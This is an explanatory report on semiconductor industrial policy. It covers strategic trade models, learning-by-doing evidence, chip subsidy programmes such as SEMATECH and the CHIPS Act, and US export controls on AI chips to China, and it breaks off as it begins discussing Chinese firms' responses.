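# Industrial policy and strategic trade theory in semiconductors and AI

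## Economic models and what they predict for chipmaking

Industrial policy is government action meant to change which industries a country has, for a stated goal such as growth or national security. Strategic trade policy is a narrower idea that economists developed in the early 1980s. It uses trade measures and subsidies to change how a few large rival firms in different countries compete, usually to shift profits from foreign firms to domestic ones. "Strategic" refers to this rivalry, in which each firm must consider what the others will do, but people who argue about semiconductors often also use the word to mean "important to the military".

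Making a chip usually involves several firms in different countries. Designers such as Nvidia and Qualcomm lay out the circuits. Most designers are "fabless", meaning they own no factory, and send their work to a foundry, a firm that manufactures chips designed by others. The Taiwanese government set up the leading foundry, TSMC, in 1987. Foundries depend on equipment makers such as the Dutch firm ASML, whose machines print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Other companies test and package the finished chips. A few firms, including Intel, both design and manufacture chips. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) reports that Taiwan makes about 59 percent of all outsourced wafers and American foundries about 4 percent. Bown and Wang (2024) attribute present concern about the industry to the risk of having so much production in a few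 parts of East Asia and to China's rise as a chipmaker.

### The Brander–Spencer model

In ordinary trade theory, a government has no reason to subsidise exports, because the subsidy only makes goods cheaper for foreigners at the expense of taxpayers at home. Brander and Spencer (1984), in *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry*, showed that a government can have a reason to do so when there are so few producers that prices stay above cost.

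In their model, the home government first commits to a subsidy per unit exported. A home firm and a foreign firm then simultaneously choose how much to produce, and sell all of it in a third country. Economists call this quantity competition, or Cournot competition. Suppose that the price equals 100 minus total output and that each unit costs 40 to make. If the foreign firm produces y units, the home firm earns the most by producing (60 − y)/2, and the foreign firm's best reply has the same form. Each firm's output is the best reply to the other's only if both make 20 units. The price is then 60 and each firm earns 400.

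If the home government pays a subsidy of 15 per unit, the home firm acts as if its unit cost were 25, and its best reply becomes (75 − y)/2. In the new equilibrium, the home firm produces 30 units and the foreign firm 15, at a price of 55. The home firm earns a profit of 900, including 450 in subsidies, so the country's income net of the subsidy is 450, which is 50 more than before. Foreign profit falls to 225.

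The home firm could not have achieved this alone. If it had simply announced that it would make 30 units, its rival would have had no reason to believe it, because an unsubsidised firm facing a foreign output of 15 does better to make only 22.5. With the subsidy, 30 is the home firm's best choice, so the foreign firm cuts back. A subsidy rate of 15 gives the home firm exactly the advantage it would have if it could move first. The government's commitment must be credible, because the subsidy changes nothing if the foreign firm expects the government to back out.

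The foreign government has the same incentive. If both subsidise, each at its best reply to the other, both pay 12 per unit.

| | Output (home, foreign) | Price | Home income, net of subsidy | Foreign income, net of subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidies | 20, 20 | 60 | 400 | 400 |
| Home subsidy of 15 | 30, 15 | 55 | 450 | 225 |
| Both subsidise at 12 | 24, 24 | 52 | 288 | 288 |

Both countries end up well below 400, but neither gains by stopping alone. A government that dropped its subsidy while the other kept paying 12 would reduce its country's income from 288 to 256. Spencer and Brander (2008), in their dictionary entry *strategic trade policy*, treat this prisoner's dilemma as a reason for trade agreements that restrict export subsidies. Buyers in the third country gain in both subsidy cases because they get more goods at a lower price.

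### How fragile the gain is

In the example, the subsidy of 15 costs the government 450 for a net gain of 50, but this calculation treats a dollar of tax and a dollar of profit as equal. Taxes discourage some work and investment, so a dollar of revenue costs the economy more than a dollar. The gain disappears once that extra cost reaches about 11 cents per dollar of revenue. Brander (1995), in *Strategic Trade Policy*, cites a range of 17 to 56 cents. At 17 cents, a smaller subsidy still produces a gain, and the best rate of about 5 per unit adds about 8 to an income of 400. Above 33 cents, every subsidy causes a net loss, and the government does better to tax exports. Foreign ownership also reduces the gain, because foreign shareholders' share of the profit leaves the country. If they own a tenth of the home firm, the subsidy of 15 gains nothing even if raising taxes has no extra cost.

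Brander also points out that the best subsidy rises with the home firm's cost advantage. If the home firm's unit cost rises from 40 to 50, the best subsidy falls from 15 to 10 and the gain from it falls from 50 to about 22. Firms that need help to compete are therefore the least attractive targets for profit shifting. A government that subsidises chip factories because they cost more to run at home than in Taiwan needs a justification other than profit shifting.

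The most damaging result came from Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman in 1986. They assumed that firms compete by setting prices (Bertrand competition) rather than quantities, and found that the best policy was then an export tax. When firms choose quantities, a home firm that expands causes its rival to contract, but when they choose prices and their products differ somewhat, a home firm that cuts its price causes its rival to cut too. A subsidy therefore leaves both firms earning less on each sale. A tax raises the home firm's price, which lets the foreign firm raise its own and sends some customers back to the home firm. The home firm's profit and the tax revenue together exceed what the firm would have earned untaxed. The foreign firm also gains, while buyers pay higher prices. Brander therefore describes the tax as helping the two firms collude, with no profit shifting involved.

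A government would therefore have to know how chipmakers compete before it knew even whether to subsidise or tax them, and how they compete is not obvious. Plants take years to build, which suggests that firms mainly choose capacity, as in the quantity model. But firms with idle plants can compete on price, and according to industry figures, chipmakers used between 43 and 78 percent of their wafer capacity in 1978–92.

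The effect of a subsidy also depends on the number of firms. When there are many home firms and few foreign ones, the home firms already compete harder than is best for their country, and a subsidy makes this worse. If new firms can enter freely, there may be no excess profit to capture. Krugman (1987), in *Is Free Trade Passé?*, cites work by Ignatius Horstmann and James Markusen on markets with room for four or five firms, where new entrants compete the profit away and the subsidy goes to foreign customers as a lower price. Memory chips looked like this for a long time, with one firm introducing a new generation and later facing as many as 20 competitors. Leading-edge foundry work, where TSMC dominates, fits the assumption of few firms much better.

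Scarce inputs also limit what a subsidy can achieve. Avinash Dixit and Grossman considered several concentrated industries that all draw on one limited pool of scientists. A subsidy to one industry pulls scientists out of the others, so the profit the subsidized industry gains abroad must be weighed against the profit the others lose. If the industries are alike and the pool is fixed, subsidizing them all equally achieves nothing.

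### Free trade as a rule of thumb

The Brander–Spencer model is part of the "new trade theory", which Paul Krugman helped found. The older theory explained trade by comparative advantage, in which countries differ in technology and resources and each exports what it is relatively good at making. Krugman and others added increasing returns. If a product gets cheaper to make as output grows, even two identical countries gain by specialising in different goods and trading them. But large-scale production also tends to leave an industry with few firms, and where prices exceed costs, nobody can prove that the market outcome is best.

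Krugman accepted that this could justify intervention, both to shift profits and to support industries whose knowledge benefits other firms, but he argued against it. Economists had no reliable models of how small groups of large firms behave, and nobody could say whether a dollar of semiconductor research brought outsiders ten cents of benefit or ten dollars. Entry by new firms and competition for resources would reduce any gain. The remaining gain had to be weighed against the risk of retaliation and the risk of capture by lobbies, which is considerable when a policy gives large sums to a few firms and spreads the cost over everyone else. He concluded that free trade was still a sensible rule of thumb, simple enough for countries to agree on and enforce, but that economists could no longer present it as proven to be optimal. His argument depends on the gains being small, which is an empirical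 question.

### Learning and the infant-industry argument

An older case for helping chipmakers is the infant-industry argument. According to this argument, a new industry has high costs only because it is new, so temporary support can help it until it can compete unaided. Chipmaking costs do fall with experience. Early in a product's life, as much as 90 percent of output may be defective, and with practice the share can fall below 10 percent. Economists measure this learning-by-doing as the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. At a rate of 20 percent, three doublings cut the cost roughly in half.

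A steep learning curve does not by itself justify a subsidy. A firm that expects its costs to fall can sell cheaply at first and treat the early losses as an investment. Goldberg and colleagues explain that if the firm keeps all the benefit of what it learns, its production decisions are already the right ones for society and a subsidy is redundant, unless there is another market failure. For example, lenders might refuse to finance a sound project, or chip buyers might ignore the risk of relying on plants in one place. The classic case for support is when part of the learning spills over to other producers. A firm has no reason to count their savings, so it produces too little.

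The location of those other producers matters to a national government. Home firms benefit if the knowledge stays within the country, but if it crosses borders, part of the taxpayers' money goes to lowering foreign rivals' costs.

### Models fitted to the chip industry

In 1988, Richard Baldwin and Krugman made an early attempt to quantify these ideas by simulating the market for 16K memory chips, in which American and Japanese firms competed. They calibrated the model by taking some values from earlier studies and choosing the rest so that it reproduced the actual market. In their simulation, the closed Japanese home market gave Japanese firms the volume they needed to become exporters, but the protection still left Japan poorer overall.

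Baldwin and Krugman's simulation relied on weak inputs. It assumed a learning rate of 28 percent, which Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, traced to a simple comparison of average prices with total output over 1964–75, with no other controls. The simulation also used a single number to represent how each firm expects its rivals to react, and Krugman conceded that this method had no proper theoretical basis. His introduction to *Empirical Studies of Strategic Trade Policy* (1994) sums up this generation of models across several industries. Most of them showed modest gains when one country alone imposed modest tariffs or subsidies, and large losses from trade wars. In one case, even the choice between a tax and a subsidy depended on the modellers' prior assumptions.

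Irwin and Klenow estimated learning from quarterly shipments for 32 firms and average prices for seven generations of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, from 1974 to 1992. The firms' costs weren't public, so they inferred them from market shares, which indicate how far a firm's price exceeds its cost when firms compete on quantity. The learning rate averaged about 20 percent. A firm learned about three times as much from one more unit of its own output as from one more unit of another firm's. But the rest of the world usually produced more than three times as much as any single firm, so firms still learned more in total from others' output than from their own.

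Two of Irwin and Klenow's findings weaken the case for national subsidies. Knowledge spilled over between countries as readily as within them, so a subsidy partly benefits foreign producers. Experience with one chip generation clearly helped with the next in only two of seven cases, and product cycles last three to five years, so any advantage would be short-lived. The spillover estimates are less certain than the learning rate. Irwin and Klenow got precise ones only by simplifying how costs evolve, which they acknowledge probably overstates spillovers. But the estimated learning rate for one generation, the 1M chip, fell from 18 percent to about 1 percent when they allowed for a time trend.

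Goldberg and colleagues, in the February 2026 version of their paper, studied learning in foundries rather than in memory production. They used 17,089 quarterly survey responses from 2004–2019, in which fabless firms reported the price, quantity and country of origin of the wafers they bought. They estimate a learning rate of 22.3 percent (95 percent confidence interval roughly 16 to 28). A foundry learns about seven times more from a unit of its own output than from a unit of the same technology made abroad, but foreign output is often more than seven times larger, so the combined spillover is again substantial. Unlike in the DRAM results, experience carries over between technologies within a foundry. That would let the effects of a subsidy outlast a single chip generation, and it helps explain why the leader is so hard to catch.

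The estimate depends heavily on one pattern in the prices. When a Chinese foundry began to offer an established technology, it started at a lower price than the Taiwanese and Japanese pioneers had, and its price then fell more slowly. Latecomers elsewhere followed the same pattern. Goldberg and colleagues interpret the low starting price as a sign that latecomers learned from the pioneers. Without spillovers across borders or between technologies, their learning rate is only 4.5 percent. They cannot rule out that state subsidies for the first years of production explain the pattern in China, but they argue that it is too widespread for subsidies to be the explanation. This argument is not conclusive, because governments in several of these countries supported their chipmakers.

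Goldberg and colleagues also use the model to estimate subsidies. They account for wages, chip quality, technology and the prices of traded inputs, and treat any remaining cost difference between countries as government support. By this measure, costs were lower than in Taiwan by 6.8 percent in Japan, 6.6 percent in South Korea, 6.3 percent in China, 6.2 percent in Singapore, 4.9 percent in Europe and 4.3 percent in the United States. In a separate count of announced policies for 2010–2022, China spent by far the most in absolute terms, but South Korea spent more relative to the size of its economy, about $51 per $1,000 of GDP against China's $42. The ranking of the two is uncertain because the Chinese total relies on a market research firm's estimates of provincial spending, and it is unknown how the firm made them. Both methods give some support to the claim that China's subsidies are not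 exceptional for its market size.

The residual may include more than subsidies, since cheap land or better management would have the same effect on it. The survey does not identify individual foundries, so the model has one supplier per country, a reasonable assumption for Taiwan but a doubtful one for the United States or Europe. The figures are averages over sixteen years that end before the large subsidy packages of the 2020s. They cover only support that lowers the cost of producing another wafer, which leaves out research subsidies and probably most grants for building plants. The exclusion of memory chips matters most for South Korea, where memory is a core business. It also means these data cannot be used to test whether the old DRAM findings still hold.

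The learning rate barely changes, from 22.3 to 22.9 percent, when Goldberg and colleagues assume price competition instead of quantity competition. That is reassuring about the learning estimate, but it also means the estimate doesn't help in choosing between the two assumptions, and so between Brander and Spencer's subsidy and Eaton and Grossman's tax. The team had not yet simulated how subsidies by one or more countries affect national income. Their newer abstract, on the website of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, still includes the finding about China but no longer mentions the learning estimates.

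## What chip subsidy programmes have produced

### The dispute over picking winners

Even where theory allows a gain from supporting an industry, a government still has to find the right industry and resist pressure to support the wrong one. Krugman worried about both problems, which critics of industrial policy sum up by saying that governments cannot "pick winners". Defenders answer that markets fail too, for example when there are learning spillovers. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024) gives national security as another example. A more reliable chip supply protects a whole country, but a firm choosing a supplier considers only its own share of that benefit.

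Juhász and colleagues also argue that a government doesn't have to pick winners consistently, as long as it can stop supporting the losers. The US Department of Energy backed loans to both Tesla and Solyndra, a solar-cell maker that failed, and one large success can pay for several failures. But withdrawing support is hard, and officials kept supporting Solyndra long after it was clearly unviable. A programme therefore needs clear benchmarks, close monitoring and a procedure for ending support.

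Early statistical studies seemed to favour the critics, because they found that industries with more subsidy or protection usually performed worse, even in Japan and South Korea. Juhász and colleagues use a simple model to show that this correlation proves little, since it could arise under either a corrupt or a competent government. A corrupt government gives most to well-connected industries, which perform poorly. A competent one gives most to the industries that market failures hold back most, but because subsidies are costly, it stops short of removing the whole handicap, and those industries still lag.

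Newer studies look for cases where something other than an industry's economic prospects determined whether it got support. Nathan Lane, one of the three reviewers, studied South Korea's drive into heavy and chemical industries in the 1970s. The government wanted to make its own weapons because its security situation had changed, and nobody abroad, including the World Bank, would finance the projects. Lane compared the targeted industries with the rest of manufacturing over time. The targeted industries raised their output and productivity and became stronger exporters. The industries that bought from them also gained.

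This is good evidence that tax breaks, cheap credit and low tariffs on inputs can change what a country produces, but weaker evidence that other governments should copy South Korea. Juhász and colleagues consider the Korean drive exceptionally effective, and Bruce Blonigen's study of steel policies found that steel-using industries in developing countries became worse exporters. An industry can also grow without repaying what the government spent on it. A study that relies on accidents of history cannot show how well officials choose what to support when firms lobby them.

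### The American response to Japan in the 1980s

Japanese firms took much of the memory-chip market from American ones in the early 1980s, and the US government responded with trade policy and research subsidies. Under the threat of American tariffs, Japan agreed in 1986 to limit its chip exports to the United States and to third countries. It also agreed that US firms should supply 20 percent of the Japanese market by 1992. When Japan missed its targets, the United States put tariffs on Japanese computers and televisions.

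Bown and Wang report that the agreement stabilised chip prices, as American chipmakers had wanted. It worked more like Eaton and Grossman's export tax than a subsidy. Japanese firms competed less aggressively, American firms could charge more, and computer makers paid more for chips. But higher prices also made it profitable for firms in other countries to enter the market. South Korea's share of US chip imports rose from 6 percent in 1987 to 16 percent in 1999, and Taiwan's doubled to 9 percent between 1989 and 1999. In 1990, five of the world's ten largest chip firms were Japanese. By 2020 none were, and Samsung and TSMC ranked second and third. The agreement was only one cause of this change, but the two-country model leaves out the possibility that firms in a third country will capture the profit.

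The research subsidy went to SEMATECH, a consortium that 14 American chipmakers formed in 1987 to improve production technology. The Department of Defense paid up to $100 million a year, about half the budget. Members contributed 1 percent of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) tested two explanations of what the consortium did. The first is that it committed members to research that also benefited other firms, which each member would otherwise have left to someone else. If so, members' total research spending should rise, and a subsidy makes sense. The second is that it let members share results and avoid duplicating work. If so, spending should fall, and firms have every reason to arrange such sharing without public money.

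One study compared SEMATECH members with non-members from 1970 to 1993, adjusting for each firm's age, its usual research intensity and industry-wide ups and downs. After SEMATECH began, non-members' research spending rose from 7.4 to 11.3 percent of sales, while members' rose only from 10.5 to 11.4 percent. After the adjustments, membership lowered research spending by between 1.0 and 1.8 percent of sales, or about $300 million a year across all members. This supports the explanation that members shared research instead of duplicating it. If they learned as much as before for less money, SEMATECH succeeded, but there was little reason to subsidise it.

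The comparison has weaknesses. It included only six of the 14 members because it was limited to firms whose main business was chips. Firms also chose whether to join, and the comparison cannot detect effects that members and non-members shared, such as better equipment that suppliers later sold to everyone. The productivity estimates were too imprecise to be informative. American chipmakers recovered after 1987, and some people credited SEMATECH. But Irwin and Klenow point out that the dollar fell at the same time, the trade agreement weakened Japanese competition, and demand shifted from memory towards microprocessors, where American firms were strong.

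### The CHIPS and Science Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion for building and equipping plants and $13 billion for research and training. It also created a tax credit, Section 48D, for firms that invest in factories making chips or chipmaking equipment. The credit began at 25 percent of the investment and is now 35 percent. A firm can claim it only if construction begins by the end of 2026. Since a leading-edge plant costs $20 billion or more and the Act normally limits grants to $3 billion per project, the credit can be worth more than the grant.

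The Department of Commerce had awarded about $31.7 billion to 24 companies for 49 projects by July 2026, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The largest awards went to Intel ($7.9 billion), TSMC ($6.6 billion), Micron (about $6.2 billion) and Samsung ($4.7 billion). Commerce normally pays in stages, as a company completes agreed milestones such as construction, installing equipment and reaching a minimum level of production. By April 2026 it had paid out $13.1 billion, including $7.9 billion to Intel. The other companies had completed 24 milestones, all by the contractual deadline, and were still working on 125.

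TSMC began volume production at its first Arizona plant in late 2024, and Intel opened a new plant there in 2025. Much of the other planned production is years away. According to CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, the leading-edge expansion may not be complete until the end of the decade, and the American share of world chipmaking capacity is about 12 percent, the same as the industry's estimate for 2020. Supporters expect a large increase in the US share of advanced logic chips, the processors with features smaller than 10 nanometres. *US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, cites a forecast that the US share of capacity for these chips will rise from almost nothing in 2022 to 28 percent in 2032.

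The research programme has gone worse. Commerce cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion that Congress had provided for it. Most of this was for a national research centre run by a nonprofit called Natcast until August 2025, when Commerce declared that the government had set up Natcast illegally. GAO estimates that the government lost $64.1 million in administrative spending and at least two years of planning. Juhász and colleagues recommend that governments withdraw support from failing projects, but here the government withdrew it before the centre had produced results to judge, and a year later it still had no detailed plan for a replacement.

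### Shares in exchange for grants

In August 2025 the US government took a 9.9 percent stake in Intel, then worth $8.9 billion. Much of the money for it came from grants that the Commerce Department had promised Intel but not yet paid. In return, Commerce removed the remaining milestones from Intel's six projects. It agreed to treat them all as complete once Intel had spent as much on eligible costs as it was awarded, and found that Intel had already done so. Intel no longer has to report progress on the original milestones.

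A government stake gives taxpayers part of any profit, which grants don't, and keeps that part from going to foreign shareholders. But a company that already has the cash can build, pay debts or wait, whereas a payment that depends on finishing a plant gives it a reason to finish. The stake may also make it harder for the government to stop supporting a failing company. Klaassen (2026) points out in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* that the US government became Intel's largest shareholder and now holds stakes in 40 companies, without an exit strategy.

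The Department of Commerce has since made equity a routine condition. On 29 July 2026 it announced letters of intent, which are not yet final awards, for $874 million in research funding to seven firms. The government would take a minority stake in each. GlobalFoundries could receive up to $300 million to connect AI processors with light instead of electrical signals, and Kepler up to $245 million for a new type of AI memory. The rest would go to Multibeam, Extropic, Thintronics, OBSIDIA and Aeluma. Cytera (2026), in *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, welcomes the move away from foundries towards bottlenecks in AI computing, where he thinks modest public sums can attract private capital. He also says the funding avoids permanent state ownership, but this will be true only if the government eventually sells its shares.

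### How much investment the subsidies caused

The main test of a chip subsidy is additionality, the investment it causes beyond what firms would have made without it. Nobody has published a convincing estimate of additionality for the CHIPS Act. Supporters often cite the hundreds of billions of dollars that chipmakers have promised to invest in the United States, but these totals include plants that firms would have built anyway.

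The effect of the CHIPS Act subsidies is hard to estimate because companies began investing before they received any grants. The first grant came in December 2023, but TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Micron had all announced American projects by 2022, and many firms had started building. They said they expected federal money, so the early start is consistent with a large effect of the subsidies or with none. The pandemic and then AI also drove up chip sales while the government was handing out support, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the subsidies from that of demand. The Washington Examiner's *Why the CHIPS Act fell short of its strategic promise* points out that a grant for a plant also frees company funds for other uses, including share buybacks.

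GAO's list of Commerce's selection criteria for makers of materials and equipment includes whether the applicant showed that its project needed government support, listed last of six. The criteria for chip plants don't include this test, though officials did analyse companies' expected profits and costs when they set the size of recent awards.

The higher tax credit almost certainly paid for some investment that was already under way. Bloomberg Tax's *Semiconductor Tax Credit Boost Only Helps Projects in Progress* made this criticism of an early draft that set the rate at 30 percent. The final law raised the rate from 25 to 35 percent without extending the deadline. On a $20 billion plant, that increase is worth up to $2 billion to a company that may have already committed to the project at the old rate. The increase could still matter for a project that was close to cancellation or one that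 could start before the deadline.

Economists can test the effect on employment more directly, by comparing places. Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2026), in *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act*, compared counties that had a chip industry with counties that had other high-tech industries, assuming that employment in the two groups would have followed similar trends without the Act. They estimate that the Act added 15,000 to 16,000 jobs in the chip industry and another 15,000 to 30,000 in related sectors. According to the Brookings Institution's *Employment impacts of the CHIPS Act*, hiring in the chip counties began to outpace hiring in the other counties a year before the Act became law. Those early jobs belong in the estimate if firms were hiring in expectation of subsidies, but if firms were responding to the chip shortage of 2021, the estimate includes jobs that would have existed without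 the Act.

*Where the CHIPS Fall*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found an even smaller gain in factory employment in the county around Phoenix, Arizona, where TSMC and Intel are building. It compares the county with a weighted combination of similar places. Total employment rose substantially, mostly in construction, but chip manufacturing employment had no measurable net change, as new plants hired people while existing ones cut jobs.

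The cost per job is therefore high so far, at roughly $2 million in awards ($31.7 billion divided by about 15,500 chip-industry jobs), excluding the tax credit. That figure should fall as plants open, and counting jobs in related sectors would lower it now. Before most of the plants existed, economists at the Peterson Institute for International Economics forecast 43,000 permanent jobs at about $185,000 per job per year, according to IBJ's *CHIPs act to ramp up U.S. semiconductor production*. That annual cost is twice what the average American chip worker earns. But the Act's main aim was a secure supply of chips, and a plant can serve that aim without employing many people.

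The tax credit's approaching deadline has reopened the argument. Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the credit a data-centre subsidy and argues that Congress should let it expire on schedule. The credit was designed for factories and did not cover AI data centres when OpenAI asked the government in 2025 to extend it to them. Data centres can still gain indirectly if chipmakers pass the credit on in lower prices, but chipmakers have little reason to do so while AI demand exceeds supply. They then keep more of the money, though they might have expanded without it.

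ITIF wants Congress to extend the credit and widen it to chip design. It considers the credit more important than the grants and cites 17 new chip plants and eight new packaging and supply facilities. Like the investment totals, the count of new plants doesn't separate the effect of the credit from the effects of grants, tariffs or demand. The industry association SEMI has also taken companies' tax specialists to Congress to lobby for an extension.

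### China, Europe, Japan and South Korea

China set up a national investment fund for chips, known as the Big Fund, in 2014. A year later, China's "Made in China 2025" plan set market-share targets for Chinese chipmakers. The fund has raised tens of billions of dollars, and its third phase, launched in 2024, has capital of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. The government also offers tax exemptions and cheap land, and local governments add their own support.

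The clearest gain has been in older types of chips, which go into cars and household appliances. China produces these in large volumes but at low margins. If state support keeps prices down, much of its benefit goes to customers, some of them abroad, which is the opposite of profit shifting. Bown and Wang judged in 2024 that SMIC, China's leading foundry, was several years behind TSMC in advanced chips, and that Chinese firms did not lead in any part of the supply chain. They attribute this to a late start, small scale, a shortage of experienced engineers and foreign export controls.

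Some of the money was wasted. Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip conglomerate, was among the most heavily supported firms. Over five years, its government support exceeded 30 percent of its annual revenue. It defaulted on its debts in 2020 and was restructured under court supervision. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators detained several people connected with the Big Fund, including its head. These cases show that critics' fears about capture are realistic, but they are too few to show whether the programme as a whole was worth its cost.

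The European Union passed its own Chips Act in 2023 to raise Europe's share of world production to 20 percent by 2030. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2025 that Europe was very unlikely to reach this target, and cited a European Commission forecast of 11.7 percent. Announced plants are not always built, as Germany found when it offered Intel nearly €10 billion for two plants and Intel cancelled them in 2025. However, TSMC and three European firms are building a plant in Dresden with €5 billion from the German government.

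Japan has paid for both foreign expertise and a new domestic firm. It gave TSMC more than $3 billion for a plant in Kyushu that began volume production in late 2024, and promised Micron $1.3 billion. The domestic firm, Rapidus, is trying to make leading-edge chips with help from IBM. South Korea relies more on tax credits for Samsung and SK Hynix. These are easier to administer and don't require the government to choose projects, but both firms already invested heavily, so the credits may pay for much that they would have built anyway.

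Taiwan has had the most striking success. Its government put $100 million into TSMC's first foundry in the 1980s, and TSMC became one of the most valuable companies in the world. But people remember TSMC because it succeeded, and a fair test of chip subsidies would count every similar investment that Taiwan and other governments made.

### Taiwan and the case for resilience

TSMC's success also concentrated advanced chip production in Taiwan, a problem that many of the new programmes are meant to solve. An industry estimate from 2021 put 92 percent of world production of logic chips below 10 nanometres in Taiwan and the other 8 percent in South Korea. An earthquake, a blockade or a war could cut off most of the supply at once. Chip buyers would bear only part of the loss, so they may accept too much of this risk.

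Subsidies for plants elsewhere then work like insurance, and their value depends on how likely a blockade is and how much damage they would prevent. Suppose a blockade would cost the US economy $500 billion and has a 2 percent chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $10 billion a year. If American plants would prevent a fifth of the damage, they are worth $2 billion a year in security alone, about the annual cost of the $31.7 billion in awards spread over 15 years. If the chance is 0.2 percent, they are worth $200 million a year. Nobody knows the real probability, so reasonable people can disagree about the CHIPS Act even if they agree about its effect on jobs and investment.

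Subsidies meant to insure against shortages also have to support the right kinds of chips. The 2021 shortage, which did much to get the CHIPS Act passed, mainly involved older chips for cars and appliances, but the Act reserves only $2 billion for these. Domestic production can be disrupted too, as it was in February 2021, when a winter storm in Texas shut down several chip plants around Austin and made the shortage worse. And a country that spreads production over more places gives up some of the savings from large plants and nearby suppliers.

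The concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan may help protect the island, an idea the journalist Craig Addison popularised as the "silicon shield" in a 2001 book. China's electronics industry needs Taiwanese chips, so an attack would damage China's own economy, and other countries that depend on the same plants have a reason to defend Taiwan. If this is right, moving production abroad weakens Taiwan's protection even though it makes the world's chip supply safer.

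There is little evidence that Taiwan's "silicon shield" deters China from invading. Military deterrence could explain equally well why China has not invaded. Chinese leaders might accept a severe economic loss over what they regard as their own territory, and China has less to lose as it makes more of its own chips and as export controls cut it off from the best foreign ones. Cytera expects Taiwan to remain at the centre of chipmaking despite TSMC's planned $165 billion American expansion. This is consistent with the forecast ITIF cites, in which 72 percent of capacity for advanced logic chips would still be outside the United States in 2032, though not all of it in Taiwan.

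## What studies of export controls have found

An export control forbids the sale of a good or technology abroad or requires a licence for it. It gives up sales that a profit-shifting subsidy would try to win from foreign rivals, so it looks perverse in the Brander–Spencer model. In the earlier example, each firm sold 20 units and earned 400. If the home government bans its own firm from that market, the foreign firm sells 30 units at a price of 70 and earns 900. The buyers get 30 units instead of 40 and pay more for each. A government would choose this only if it wanted to hold the buyers back, for example because they supply a rival's army. Even then, the ban makes the foreign producer richer and gives it more reason to invest.

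Export controls are more effective when buyers have no other producer to turn to. Many global networks depend on a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from it. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this use of power "weaponized interdependence" in 2019. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. The United States claims authority over goods that foreign firms, such as ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, make with American technology, software or equipment, which almost every advanced chip plant uses.

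### American controls since 2022

The first Trump administration mostly restricted sales to particular companies, above all Huawei. In October 2022 the Biden administration began to restrict sales of whole classes of chips and equipment to all of China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the controls imposed up to September 2025.

| Date | Step |
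|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States requires licences for advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia designs slower versions for China, the A800 and H800. |
| October 2023 | New thresholds cover the A800 and H800, and Nvidia designs the H20. Japan and the Netherlands restrict some of their own equipment in the same year. |
| December 2024 | The controls extend to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and to more equipment. |
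| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing of AI chips. The second Trump administration announces in May that it will not enforce the rule. |
| August 2025 | The government approves sales of the H20 in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. |
| January 2026 | Officials begin to review sales of the much stronger H200 case by case. |
| November 2026 | A new rule requires licences for chips in data centres abroad that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. |

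According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, Nvidia's H200 is six times as powerful as the other American chips that China was allowed to buy. From December 2025 to May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, approved licences to sell 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to China. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million, according to House committee records cited in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies.

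Far fewer chips seem to have arrived in China than the United States approved. The records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, which would be about 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them but did not explain why. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because the Chinese government, which wants to reduce dependence on American technology, had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

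### The government's share of the sales

FDD describes the H200 agreement as giving the US government 25 percent of the sales revenue, but legally it is an import tariff. The law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff on certain advanced* explains that a January 2026 presidential proclamation put a 25 percent tariff on a narrow set of advanced chips not intended for use in the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and under the arrangement the tariff applies when the chips enter the United States on their way to China. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) notes that the proclamation rules this out.

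The detour may be a way to avoid two legal restrictions. The Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and a statute forbids BIS from charging for licences. The Congressional Research Service raised both points about the government's earlier 15 percent share of H20 sales.

For a chip that takes this route, the tariff works as an export tax. It would raise $600 million on $2.4 billion of sales, or less if the chips' customs value is below their sale price. It probably lacks the advantage of Eaton and Grossman's export tax, which depends on a foreign rival raising its price in response. If the H200 has no close Chinese competitor, Nvidia can already charge the price that earns it the most, so the tax moves money from Nvidia to the Treasury and reduces sales somewhat. The tax also does little for security, because it doesn't make the chips that are sold any less useful to an army.

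### How Chinese firms responded

The strongest evidence that controls can stimulate innovation in the target country comes from a 2007 US rule restricting sales to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials had drafted a list of 77 product categories, then dropped 18 after a review. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

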